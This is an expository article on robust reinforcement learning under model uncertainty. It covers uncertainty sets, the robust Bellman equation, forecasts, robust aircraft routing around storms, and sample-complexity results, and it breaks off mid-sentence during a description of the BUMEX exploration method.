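# Robust reinforcement learning under model uncertainty using prior knowledge and forecasts

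## Model error, prior knowledge, forecasts and uncertainty sets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. The program often does much of its learning on a model of the system, such as a robot simulator or a table of probabilities estimated from old records, rather than on the system itself. Models are never quite right, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does very well on the model can do badly in use. Robust reinforcement learning looks for policies that still perform acceptably when the model is wrong. The hard part is deciding how much model error to allow for. Guarding against every conceivable error produces an overly cautious policy, so the designer's prior knowledge of the system and forecasts for the next few hours or days matter a great deal.

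### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a transition kernel $P$. The kernel gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

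A policy $\pi$ earns a stream of rewards, and its discounted return is their sum, with each reward multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. The value function is the expected return from each starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \big]$$

The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \Big\}$$

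The value of a state is thus the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, under the best action. This reduces an infinitely long plan to one choice per state. A program can solve the equation by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Taking the maximizing action in each state is then an optimal policy, which needs neither memory nor randomness.

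A small example will do for most of what follows. Every morning an operator either runs a machine or services it. Running earns 10, unless the machine breaks, in which case the day ends with a loss of 50, repair included. Servicing earns a certain 3. The machine works again the next morning whatever happened, so there is only one state to decide in, and the Bellman equation comes down to comparing single days. If the machine breaks with probability $p$, a day of running is worth

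$$10(1-p) - 50p = 10 - 60p$$

At $p = 0.10$, running yields 4 per day and servicing yields 3, so the operator should run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of running every day is $4/(1-0.9) = 40$, compared with 30 for servicing every day.

### Not knowing the odds

Even an operator who knows that $p$ is exactly 0.10 cannot tell whether the machine will break today. The MDP's kernel already represents this kind of uncertainty, which is due to chance. Not knowing whether $p$ is 0.10 or 0.15 is a different kind. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, use the standard terms "aleatoric uncertainty" for chance within a process and "epistemic uncertainty" for missing knowledge about it. A car does not reach the same speed every time a fixed force accelerates it, and that variation is aleatoric. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg,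 the uncertainty is epistemic, and better weighing reduces it. An MDP with an uncertain kernel involves both kinds, because outcomes are random and the decision maker does not know their exact probabilities.

Model error is epistemic uncertainty about the gap between the kernel used to compute the policy and the kernel of the real system. Suppose the operator estimated the breakdown probability of 0.10 from 10 breakdowns in 100 days of running. A rough 90% confidence interval is then 0.05 to 0.15. If the true probability is 0.15, a day of running is worth only 1, and servicing is better. An operator who trusts the estimate and runs every day would then collect a discounted return of 10, compared with the 40 predicted by the model and the 30 available from servicing.

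With 100 breakdowns in 1,000 days, the interval narrows to roughly 0.084 to 0.116, and running the machine is worth slightly more than 3 for every breakdown probability in that range. More records reduce the uncertainty about the breakdown rate, but the machine still breaks down one day in ten. But the extra records come only from running the machine, so an operator who services it every day to be safe never gets them.

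The example is sensitive because the decision changes at $p = 7/60$, about 0.117, which is not far above the estimate. Larger problems tend to be more sensitive, since an error in one row of the kernel changes the value of one state and, through the Bellman equation, of every state that leads to it. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes that values depend on the kernel in a complicated way, and that it is unclear whether a policy that does well on the estimated kernel does well even on kernels close to it. Badings and colleagues make the stronger claim that optimal policies are "usually highly sensitive" to small changes in the probabilities. Roboticists call this problem the simulation-to-reality gap, which Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a significant drop in performance when a policy is used outside the simulator.

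### The max-min objective

The robust answer is to stop planning for a single kernel. The designer writes down an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, containing every kernel that the policy must survive, and looks for the policy whose worst return over the set is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; R(\pi, P)$$

Here $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under kernel $P$, and the inner minimum is the policy's robust value. One can read the formula as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an imaginary opponent then picks the kernel that gives it the lowest return. If $p$ can be anywhere in [0.05, 0.15], the opponent picks 0.15, running has a robust value of 1 a day, and servicing is the robust choice.

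A common way to build the set is to start from a nominal model, the single best guess, and include every kernel within some distance $\sigma$ of it. Chen and colleagues mostly use two measures of distance, one of which is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the machine this is $|p - 0.10|$, so $\sigma = 0.05$ gives the interval [0.05, 0.15] again. At $\sigma = 0$ the problem is an ordinary MDP again. The operator's decision changes at a $\sigma$ of about 0.017, so it can depend on the value of $\sigma$ that somebody chooses.

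If the operator optimizes for the nominal model alone, running is worth 4, so the operator runs. Optimizing for the average over models also requires a probability for each value of $p$. If all values between 0.05 and 0.15 are equally likely, the average is again 0.10 and running is again worth 4. The two methods agree here only because the payoff is linear in $p$; over many steps they generally differ. Domain randomization, which trains one robot policy across many randomly varied simulators, optimizes this kind of average. Its weakness is the source of the probabilities. As Badings and colleagues argue about the mass of the car, a range alone gives no reason to consider one value more likely than another.

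Moos and colleagues object that the worst-case objective is too conservative because it ignores what the designer knows about likelihoods. A conservative policy gives up performance in ordinary conditions to guard against models that do not occur. If $p$ is really 0.10, the operator who services gives up 1 a day. If it is 0.05, the loss is 4 a day, while servicing gains only 2 a day if $p$ is 0.15. Whether servicing is worthwhile depends on how plausible the upper end of the range is, but the max-min formula does not take plausibility into account. It counts a value of 0.149 in full and ignores 0.151. Distributionally robust optimization is a compromise in which the opponent picks the worst probability distribution from a set of them. Under this approach, an operator who could say only that $p$ averages at most 0.11 would run.

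The change of objective also removes some of the convenience of ordinary MDPs. Grand-Clément proves that for a general uncertainty set, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method always works. The best policy may also need memory. In one of his examples, the decision maker repeatedly returns to a fork where one branch leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with a reward of 0. The uncertainty set contains two kernels, which differ only in which branch leads to which state. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at every visit, but a policy with memory needs only one toss, because the resulting reward reveals the kernel. At $\gamma = 0.9$ their worst-case returns are about 2.4 and 4.3. Experimenting is not always worthwhile, though. In the machine problem, each trial day loses 2 if $p$ is 0.15, so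 the max-min policy is to service forever without learning $p$. When the uncertainty in each state and action is independent of the rest, a robust version of the Bellman equation restores both efficient computation and memoryless optimal policies.

### What knowledge and forecasts add

A smaller uncertainty set reduces conservatism, but there must be a good reason for making it smaller. One is knowledge of the model class, the family of models assumed to contain the true system, such as all linear systems with bounded disturbances or all machines of a certain design. The uncertainty set contains the models the designer chooses to guard against, which are often the whole model class. If an engineer knows from the design of the bearings that the breakdown probability cannot exceed 0.11, the set shrinks to [0.05, 0.11], the worst case for running rises to 3.4, and running becomes the robust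 choice every day.

A forecast is information about particular future states, transitions or external inputs that is available before acting. It can also narrow the uncertainty set for a single day. If the operator learns in the morning that today's load will be low, and low load caps the breakdown probability at 0.08, running is worth at least 5.2 today. Tomorrow, without such a forecast, the set is [0.05, 0.15] again and the operator goes back to servicing.

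A forecast differs from a better model, and Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two clearly in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead*. In their framing, the environment draws a table from the kernel at every step, listing the next state that would follow each state and action. The kernel is the same with or without look-ahead, but a decision maker with look-ahead sees the table before acting, while in a standard MDP it stays hidden until after the action.

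For the machine, the table is a ticket drawn each morning, and with $p = 0.10$ one ticket in ten reads "breaks if run". Knowing the model means knowing that proportion, while a perfect forecast reveals today's ticket. With that forecast, an operator would service the machine on the one day in ten when it would break and run it on the others, for an average of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 3 = 9.3$ a day. Without the forecast the best average is 4, and more past records cannot raise it because the operator already knows $p$. A forecast can therefore remove some of the uncertainty that the model treats as irreducible chance, so what counts as irreducible depends on what one can observe before acting.

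Real forecasts are less precise than a ticket. In *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a forecast as a new set of next-state probabilities for the coming steps, and require that these average to the ordinary kernel. Say half of all days have a light load and $p = 0.05$, and the other half have a heavy load and $p = 0.15$. The average is still 0.10. An operator who knows the load forecast earns 7 by running on light days and 3 by servicing on heavy days, for an average of 5 a day instead of 4. The gain comes entirely from the days when the forecast changes the decision. It can be far larger in long problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information* (2024) cites a result that, with $A$ actions and $H$ steps, seeing the immediate transitions in advance can multiply the reward by up to $A^{H/2}$ even when the agent knows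 all the probabilities, though this is an upper limit rather than a typical gain.

### Predictive control and Gaussian processes

Model predictive control (MPC) is the most common way to use forecasts. At each step, the controller predicts the outcomes of different plans over a short horizon, finds the best plan, and carries out only its first action. It then measures the new state and solves the problem again with the horizon moved one step forward. Replanning from the measured state corrects some of the model's errors, but it does not make the controller robust in the max-min sense. The model is typically deterministic, as *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and a plan made with a deterministic model does not explicitly account for uncertainty. To come close to an optimal policy, MPC needs a suitable horizon, a suitable cost to represent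 everything beyond it, and a model close enough to the true dynamics (*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, 2025). MPC would not help with the machine, because its days are independent. Planning over a week of load forecasts would help if a service today lowered the risk for the rest of the week.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns both a prediction and an uncertainty at every point, which helps the user judge how far to trust a model learned from data. The user supplies a prior guess at the unknown function and a covariance function, which describes how strongly outputs at neighbouring inputs are correlated. *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains that, after conditioning on the data, the posterior mean is the prediction and the posterior variance measures the uncertainty. In a one-dimensional example in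 *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), five observations are enough to shrink the uncertainty band sharply near the data, while it stays wide elsewhere. An operator could fit such a model to bearing temperature against load and get an uncertainty set that is narrow at familiar loads and wide at untried ones.

The band depends on the fitted assumptions. According to *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), the variance measures uncertainty about the model under those assumptions and excludes observation noise. If the temperature rises smoothly up to some load and then jumps, a covariance function that assumes smoothness can produce a narrow band in the wrong place.

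### When the cap is false

Any information that shrinks a set carries the same risk, because the max-min guarantee covers only the models inside the set. Suppose the engineer was mistaken about the bearings and $p$ is really 0.15. The operator runs the machine, believing that this is worth at least 3.4 a day, when it is worth only 1. Servicing, the max-min choice under the wider set, would have earned 3. At $p = 0.20$, running loses 2 a day. The calculation cannot reveal the mistake, because it gives 3.4 whether or not the cap is true.

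Experience would not expose the mistake quickly either. At $p = 0.15$ the operator should expect 15 breakdowns in 100 days of running, but a machine within the cap, with $p = 0.11$, would have 15 or more about 13% of the time. An operator who relies on a false forecast of low load, and gets $p = 0.15$, has a day worth 1 when the forecast implied at least 5.2. This shortfall is larger than the one from the false cap, but it lasts only a day. Because there are many forecasts, the operator can also compare past ones with what happened and widen the next day's set to match their errors. An engineering assumption has no such record, and a wrong one keeps costing money until somebody questions it.

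## Routing aircraft around storms with uncertain storm probabilities

Weather forecasts for air traffic had a poor track record around 2001. Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, cite verification figures for the thunderstorm forecast that US airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then shared. It detected 28% of storms, and 75% of its warnings were false alarms. The FAA wanted at least 80% detection and at most 20% false alarms. Dispatchers still planned routes three to four hours ahead and treated predicted storm zones as solid obstacles. On 19 May 2001, aircraft stayed out of a huge area because of a forecast, but the weather there turned out to be fine. Weather caused about 80% of US air traffic delay in June 2000 and June 2001.

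Nilim and colleagues instead let an aircraft fly towards a predicted storm and decide on its route later, following a plan that already takes that later decision into account.

### Flying towards a storm that may clear

The model uses time steps of 15 minutes, the interval between weather updates, and assumes that a pilot knows for certain the weather within 15 minutes' flight. Beyond that, each storm zone is a Markov chain with two states, stormy and clear, defined by the probability that a storm persists into the next step and the probability that a clear zone turns stormy. With $m$ zones there are $2^m$ weather states. Each state of the MDP combines a weather state with the aircraft's position on a grid with points 8 nautical miles apart, and an action is the grid point to reach before the next update. The cost is the distance flown, plus a prohibitive penalty for crossing an active storm.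 Because cruising speed is constant, minimizing expected distance also minimizes expected delay.

Solving this MDP gives a policy that specifies the next grid point for every position and weather state. Unlike a fixed route, the policy can make use of the weather updates.

The test was a single simulated flight of 360 nautical miles at 480 knots. A possible storm zone lay across the route, 160 miles from the start, 8 miles thick and 384 miles wide. A storm persisted from one step to the next with probability 0.80, and a clear zone turned stormy with probability 0.25.

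Suppose, as a simplification, that the pilot can only fly straight on or head for the corner of the zone, and that a storm still there at the first update never clears. Flying straight takes 360 miles if the zone is clear and about 596 if the aircraft has to go round a storm. Heading for the corner takes about 418 miles if the zone clears and 529 if it does not. Flying straight is shorter on average when the probability of a storm is below 0.47, so a pilot who sees a clear zone at departure (0.25) should fly straight, and one who sees a storm (0.80) should head for the corner. The real policy can also pick headings in between.

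In the simulation, avoiding the zone altogether made the flight 51.5% longer than the direct route. The MDP policy, given the exact storm probabilities, reduced this to 8.02%.

That last figure looks too low for the set-up as printed. Even if the sky is clear at departure, there is a one in four chance that the zone is stormy when the aircraft arrives, and going around it adds at least 47%. Even with the option of waiting for the storm to clear, a pilot with perfect foresight would lose about 10.5% on average. The ranking of the methods is probably sound, but the percentages are best treated as approximate.

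### When the storm probabilities are themselves estimates

Nobody knows that a storm persists with probability 0.80. In the experiment the number stands for 80 persisting storms in 100 past cases, and the 0.25 for 25 new storms in 100. Nilim and colleagues therefore built an uncertainty set from the counts. If $N_{ij}$ is the number of recorded changes from weather state $i$ to weather state $j$, the set contains every transition matrix $P$ with

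$$\sum_{i,j} N_{ij} \log P_{ij} \;\ge\; \beta$$

The left side is the log-likelihood, which measures how well $P$ fits the records. It is highest when $P$ equals the observed frequencies. Lowering $\beta$ admits matrices that fit less well, and a standard large-sample formula links $\beta$ to a confidence level. For these counts, the probability that a storm persists ranges from about 0.69 to 0.88 in the 95% region, and the probability of a new storm ranges from about 0.16 to 0.36. The set is convex, which simplifies the computation.

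The robust policy minimizes the expected distance under the worst matrix in the set. When the probabilities were wrong, the ordinary MDP policy's delay rose from 8.02% to at least 25.1%, and the robust policy's delay was "almost 10% less". This presumably means percentage points, because the paper subtracts such percentages from each other elsewhere. Both policies were far better than avoiding the zone. Computing the robust policy took 8.32 seconds, compared with 3.83 seconds for the ordinary one.

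It is less clear how wrong the probabilities have to be for this to happen. Nilim and colleagues plot delay against $-\beta$ for values up to 260. The observed frequencies are at about 106, and the 95% region ends at about 109. At 260 the persistence probability could be anything from 0.08 to almost 1, which is close to knowing nothing. They report that the delay is very sensitive to small departures from the observed frequencies, but they do not say which confidence level the 25.1% belongs to. In the simplified version above, neither 95% interval reaches the switching point of 0.47, so ordinary sampling error would not change the decision, but a bad forecast easily could. The experiment supports the need for robustness to forecasts like those of 2001 more strongly than the need for robustness to the noise in 100 clean observations.

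Most delay comes from many aircraft needing the same airspace. Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong's *Multi-Aircraft Routing and Traffic Flow Management under Uncertainty* extends the model to several aircraft that must stay 5 miles apart, and lets a storm cover part of its zone. For two crossing flights, planning both routes jointly removed about 63% of the extra distance that avoiding the storm zone entirely would have added, but took 7.46 minutes to compute. Planning the flights one at a time in order of priority removed about 57% and took 8.31 seconds, and a third aircraft added only 4.84 seconds. Both this paper and the 2004 version, Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Algorithms for Air Traffic Flow Management under Stochastic Environments*, assume that the storm probabilities are known, and the robust experiment still covers only one aircraft and one storm.

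### The robust Bellman equation

The routing uses robust dynamic programming, which Nilim and El Ghaoui set out for any finite MDP in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. According to Ou and Bi (2024) in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Garud Iyengar independently arrived at a similar formulation, and work on MDPs with imprecisely known probabilities goes back to 1973.

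The key assumption is that the uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular. Each state $s$ and action $a$ has a set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of possible next-state distributions, and the uncertainty set contains every kernel formed by choosing one distribution from each $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. The imaginary opponent, which this literature calls nature, can then choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately.

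The equation follows by working backwards. Say the worst-case values with $n-1$ steps left are already known, and call them $V_{n-1}$. With $n$ steps left, the decision maker in state $s$ takes action $a$. Nature picks a distribution $p$ for this step, and also the kernel for everything afterwards. The return is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times a weighted average of the later returns, with weights $p(s')$. Weights are never negative, so nature wants each later return to be as low as possible. In a rectangular set it can have all of them at their lowest at once, whatever $p$ it has just picked. Those lowest returns are $V_{n-1}$, which leaves only the choice of $p$:

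$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big\}$$

This is the ordinary Bellman update with a small minimization inside it. Repeating the update still converges, and at least one optimal policy is still deterministic and memoryless. Nilim and El Ghaoui also prove that the value is the same whether nature commits first, the decision maker does, or they take turns.

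The derivation lets Nature pick a new $p$ at every step, so the same state may have different probabilities at noon and at 12:15. A real storm system presumably has one persistence probability all afternoon. Finding the best policy against a fixed but unknown kernel appears to be hard, so Nilim and El Ghaoui estimate the set as if the kernel were fixed and then solve the easier problem, where it may vary, which gives a conservative answer. For discounted problems with an infinite horizon, they prove that the two versions have the same value, and for discounted problems with a long finite horizon, the gap shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with every added step. These results do not cover a flight that lasts only a few steps and has no discounting.

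The derivation fails if choosing $p$ in one place restricts the choice elsewhere. Even evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard in general. Ou and Bi prove this using satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables makes every clause true, where a clause is something like "x or not-y or z". In one version of the idea, the system starts at a random clause and checks its terms one after another. The process ends with reward 0 if a check succeeds, and with reward 1 if all the checks in the clause fail. The success probabilities are uncertain, but the probability for x must be the same in every clause, and the probability for not-x must be one minus that. The worst-case expected reward is then 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast algorithm for finding the worst kernel would also give a fast algorithm for satisfiability,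 and none is known.

If the uncertainty set is rectangular, x can be true in one clause and false in the next, so every check succeeds in the worst case. This worst case is trivial to compute, but it relies on contradictory values of x.

### Computing one worst case

Suppose that, in a single update, an action can lead to three next states worth 10, 5 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average value is 8. The inner minimization finds the distribution with the lowest average within a total-variation distance of 0.1 of the nominal one. This moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the average drops to 7.

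A drop of 1 compounds over repeated updates. If every update in a problem lost 1 in this way, the values would end up $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$ lower at $\gamma = 0.9$.

Sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence spread the damage differently. The divergence of $p$ from a nominal distribution $q$ is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{p(s')}{q(s')}$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as $p$ gives more weight to outcomes that $q$ considers unlikely. The set contains every $p$ with $D(p\,\|\,q) \le \delta$. Finding the worst one looks like a search over as many unknowns as there are next states. Duality reduces it to one unknown. The trick is to drop the limit $\delta$ and charge nature a price $\lambda$ per unit of divergence instead. At any given price nature's best choice has a simple form, with $p(s')$ proportional to $q(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$, so probability drains away from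 the good states and towards the bad. What remains is to find the right price:

$$\min_{D(p\|q)\le\delta} \sum_{s'} p(s')V(s') \;=\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ -\lambda \log \sum_{s'} q(s')\, e^{-V(s')/\lambda} - \lambda\delta \Big\}$$

The right-hand side is a concave function of a single number, so a program can find its maximum by repeatedly halving an interval, however many next states there are. In the example, the distribution 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 has a divergence of about 0.046 from the nominal one. With $\delta$ set to that value, the number that maximizes the function is about 12.2, and the worst probabilities are about 0.570, 0.245 and 0.185. The average is 6.93, slightly below 7, because also raising the middle state's probability lowers the average a little further at the same divergence.

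The likelihood set from the storm experiment is also a Kullback-Leibler set, but it puts the observed frequencies $f$ first, as $D(f\,\|\,p) \le \delta$. The order matters because this set lets $p$ give some probability to transitions that were never recorded, but requires it to give some to every transition that was. With $D(p\,\|\,q)$, $p$ can rule out recorded transitions but cannot include unrecorded ones, so even the worst case excludes any kind of weather missing from the records. The likelihood set therefore seems safer when the record is short and storms are rare.

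Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer both divergence sets to the older practice of giving each probability its own interval, which is simple but can describe statistical error badly and lead to very conservative policies. With the divergence sets, robustness multiplies the computing time by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy, which is consistent with the rise from 3.83 to 8.32 seconds in the routing test. The number of storms, $m$, is a far bigger obstacle because computing time depends on $2^m$. Nilim and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten storms.

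### Are rectangular sets too pessimistic?

The usual objection to rectangularity is that it lets nature choose combinations that could never occur together. The fork from the previous section, where exactly one of two branches has a reward, is an extreme case. A rectangular set lets nature choose separately whether each branch has a reward, so nature removes the reward from both and the robust value is zero.

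The complaint barely applies to the storm test. A storm never shortens a flight, so the worst case is always the highest probability of a storm, wherever the aircraft is and whichever way it heads. Letting the probabilities vary by position and heading, or change between steps, therefore doesn't make the worst case any worse. The method is too conservative only in allowing both probabilities to be at the edge of their ranges at once, which the joint likelihood region would not permit.

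The problem changes with two storms. Suppose a flight can pass north or south of a mountain, with a possible storm on either side. Under a rectangular uncertainty set, the worst case can put all of the allowed error in the storm probabilities on the northern storm if the aircraft goes north, and on the southern storm if it goes south, so each route is evaluated at its highest allowed storm probability.

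One reply is to couple the actions. In an $s$-rectangular set, nature still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the different actions in that state are constrained jointly. Ou and Bi describe nature as choosing after it sees the action under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, but before it sees the action under $s$-rectangularity. That makes it worthwhile to randomize. If the set at the fork consists of the two possible layouts and all mixtures of them, choosing a branch by coin toss at every visit once again guarantees a positive return, while any fixed choice still has a worst case of zero. An airline might not want its dispatchers to choose routes at random, though, and a policy that must be deterministic loses some of the benefit.

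Until recently, computation was also a deterrent, because each update required solving a larger optimization problem, often with a commercial solver. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, split this problem by action. For each action, their method computes the smallest deviation from the nominal probabilities that would push the expected value below a given level. It then searches for the level at which these deviations add up to the shared allowance. For sets that measure deviation by summed absolute differences, the total time grows roughly as $S^2A\log S$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The best earlier specialized method took about $S$ times as long. Ho and colleagues report that their method runs several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and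 is often slower than solving an ordinary MDP by only a logarithmic factor. Computing time is therefore no longer a strong reason to prefer the cruder set.

The other approach is to give up rectangularity and look for special structure. Ho and colleagues point to $k$-rectangular sets, where the transition probabilities of different states may be coupled, and factor models, where a small number of underlying factors drives all the probabilities. Factor models seem to suit weather, since one front can feed every storm on the map. But they also cite a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and others that the two rectangular forms are essentially the only ones that allow dynamic programming for every reward function. A more realistic model therefore has to exploit some particular feature of the problem, such as a known list of candidate models.

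The complaint therefore holds in general, but how much it matters depends on the problem. The simple uncertainty set is adequate when the same conditions are worst for every action, as with a single storm. When the worst cases for different actions cannot occur together, coupling the actions is now computationally practical and removes some of the excess conservatism. Coupling does not rule out impossible combinations across states, which caused the problem in the satisfiability example.

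### What robustness costs in data

The nominal probabilities usually come from samples, so one can ask whether a robust policy needs more of them than an ordinary one. Theorists study this with a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action on request. They count the samples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value, with rewards between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an ordinary MDP needs

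$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

The answer for robust policies depends heavily on how the set measures distance. For total variation with radius $\sigma$, Chen and colleagues give the requirement as

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This figure is never larger than the one for an ordinary MDP and can be much smaller. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, it is a tenth as large. This is because nature can always divert a share $\sigma$ of the probability from every other state to the worst state, which brings all the values closer together. Here the values of the best and worst states can differ by at most about 9, compared with up to 100 in an ordinary MDP, and averages over a narrower range take fewer samples to estimate. However, the smaller sample gives a near-optimal robust value, which is lower and varies less across states than the ordinary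 value.

The chi-squared divergence, which sums squared differences in probability relative to the nominal values, has the opposite effect. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a radius of 1, the requirement is about 100 times the ordinary one, and Chen and colleagues show that no method can do substantially better. Their dual formula suggests why, since the worst case in it is an average minus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the next value. If every outcome is worth 1 except for one that is worth 0 and has a probability of 0.0001, that outcome lowers the average by only 0.0001 but makes the standard deviation about 0.01. A sample that misses it gives nearly the right average but an estimated penalty of zero.

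Kullback-Leibler sets were the least well understood of the three, and Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, have filled in much of the picture. What matters here is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, written $p_\wedge$. Nature can inflate a rare outcome but cannot invent one, so the learner has to have seen the rare outcomes. The best previous bound was $1/(p_\wedge(1-\gamma))$ times the ordinary requirement, however small the radius. That could not be right for tiny radii, where the problem is almost an ordinary MDP. For radii below 1, Wang and colleagues prove that the ordinary requirement times

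$$1 + \min\Big\{e^{\delta/p_\wedge},\ \frac{\sqrt{\delta}}{p_\wedge},\ \frac{1}{p_\wedge}\Big\} + \frac{\sqrt{\delta}}{1-\gamma}$$

is enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $p_\wedge = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this factor is about 111, compared with 100,000 under the older bound. When $\delta$ is smaller than both $p_\wedge$ and $(1-\gamma)^2$, robustness costs nothing extra beyond a constant.

At the other extreme, $\delta$ is so large that the worst-case model can make any possible next state certain. This happens once $\delta$ exceeds $\log(1/p_\wedge)$, about 6.9 in the example, because putting all the probability on an outcome with nominal probability $q$ uses a divergence of $\log(1/q)$. The worst case then depends only on which transitions are possible, so the learner needs about $SA/p_\wedge$ samples, enough to see each of them once, regardless of the accuracy $\varepsilon$. For intermediate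 values of $\delta$, the upper and lower bounds on the number of samples still differ by a factor of up to 100 in this example.

Together, these results support using total variation when data are scarce, but they do not settle which set describes the error best. A total-variation ball treats a shift of 0.01 as equally plausible whether the nominal probability is 0.5 or 0.0001, and it allows transitions to states that the system could never reach. A likelihood set contains only probabilities that are reasonably consistent with the records.

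All of this assumes a simulator that can sample a next state for any state and action. An aircraft or other system in operation produces only one long sequence of states and actions. Q-learning is the standard method for such data. It keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and updates it after every observed transition, without storing a kernel. The problem for robust learning is that the observed next state comes from the nominal kernel, not the worst one.

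*Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025; revised October 2026) avoids this problem for total-variation sets by altering the observations. When the next state has a high value, the algorithm sometimes replaces it with a fixed bad one. In the worked update above, it would replace the state worth 10 with the state worth 0 one time in seven. The state worth 10 then occurs with probability 0.6 and the state worth 0 with probability 0.2, which gives the correct average of 7. The algorithm uses values from an earlier stage of learning to decide what counts as high, so the alterations don't depend on the estimates it is updating.

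A Q-table takes far less memory than a stored kernel. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, the table has 100,000 entries and the kernel has a billion. However, learning with only the Q-table takes about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as the best method with a stored kernel, a disadvantage that ordinary Q-learning shares. The number of samples required also grows in inverse proportion to how often the sequence visits its rarest state-action pair. In the only earlier guarantee of this kind for a single sequence, which was for chi-squared sets, it grew with the ninth power of that inverse frequency. If a dispatcher never sends aircraft towards storms, there will be no data on doing so and the bound will be useless. Tables also require a countable list of states, so a robot arm or a walking machine needs neural networks instead.

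## Learning with a known set of candidate models

The storm policies kept one uncertainty set for the whole flight. A learner that acts repeatedly can shrink its set as it observes more, and use the set to decide what to try next. Most learners explore partly at random, which wastes time on actions that the designer already knows are poor. *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Using Bounded Uncertainty Models* (Van Hulst, Heemels and Antunes, 2025) presents BUMEX, a method that avoids some of this waste. BUMEX assumes that the learner starts with a set of models containing the true transition kernel and reward function. Such a set might come from a map, or from equations of motion with an unknown mass.

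### Bounds on the value of an action

The Q-value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It depends on the true model, which the learner does not know, but the set gives a lower bound:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \min_{r}\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

This is the robust Bellman equation with uncertain rewards added. Replacing both minima with maxima gives the upper bound $\overline{Q}(s,a)$, the value under the most favourable model. If the true model is in the set, $Q^*$ lies between the lower and upper bounds.

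Suppose one action has a value in [1, 3] and another has a value in [4, 6]. Whichever model is true, the second action is worth at least 4 and the first at most 3, so the learner can drop the first without trying it. The learner must keep a third action with a value in [3, 7], because it may be the best.

The test can fail to eliminate an action that is worse under every model in the set. In the machine example from the first section, with the engineer's cap, the breakdown probability $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.11, and running is better than servicing throughout that range. At $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the bounds are [34, 70] for running and [33.6, 66] for servicing. These overlap, so the learner keeps both actions. The upper bound for servicing combines today's 3 with a future of running the machine at $p = 0.05$, while the lower bound for running assumes $p = 0.11$ every day. The test compares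 these two bounds even though only one of the models can be true. If today were the last day, running would be worth between 3.4 and 7 and servicing exactly 3, so the learner could drop servicing. Elimination therefore works best when the difference between actions is larger than the uncertainty about future rewards.

### Choosing what to try

BUMEX also uses the bounds to decide how often to explore the remaining actions. Let $\underline{V}(s)$ be the highest lower bound in the state, which is 4 in the example with intervals. In the experiments, an action that could beat this value gets the weight

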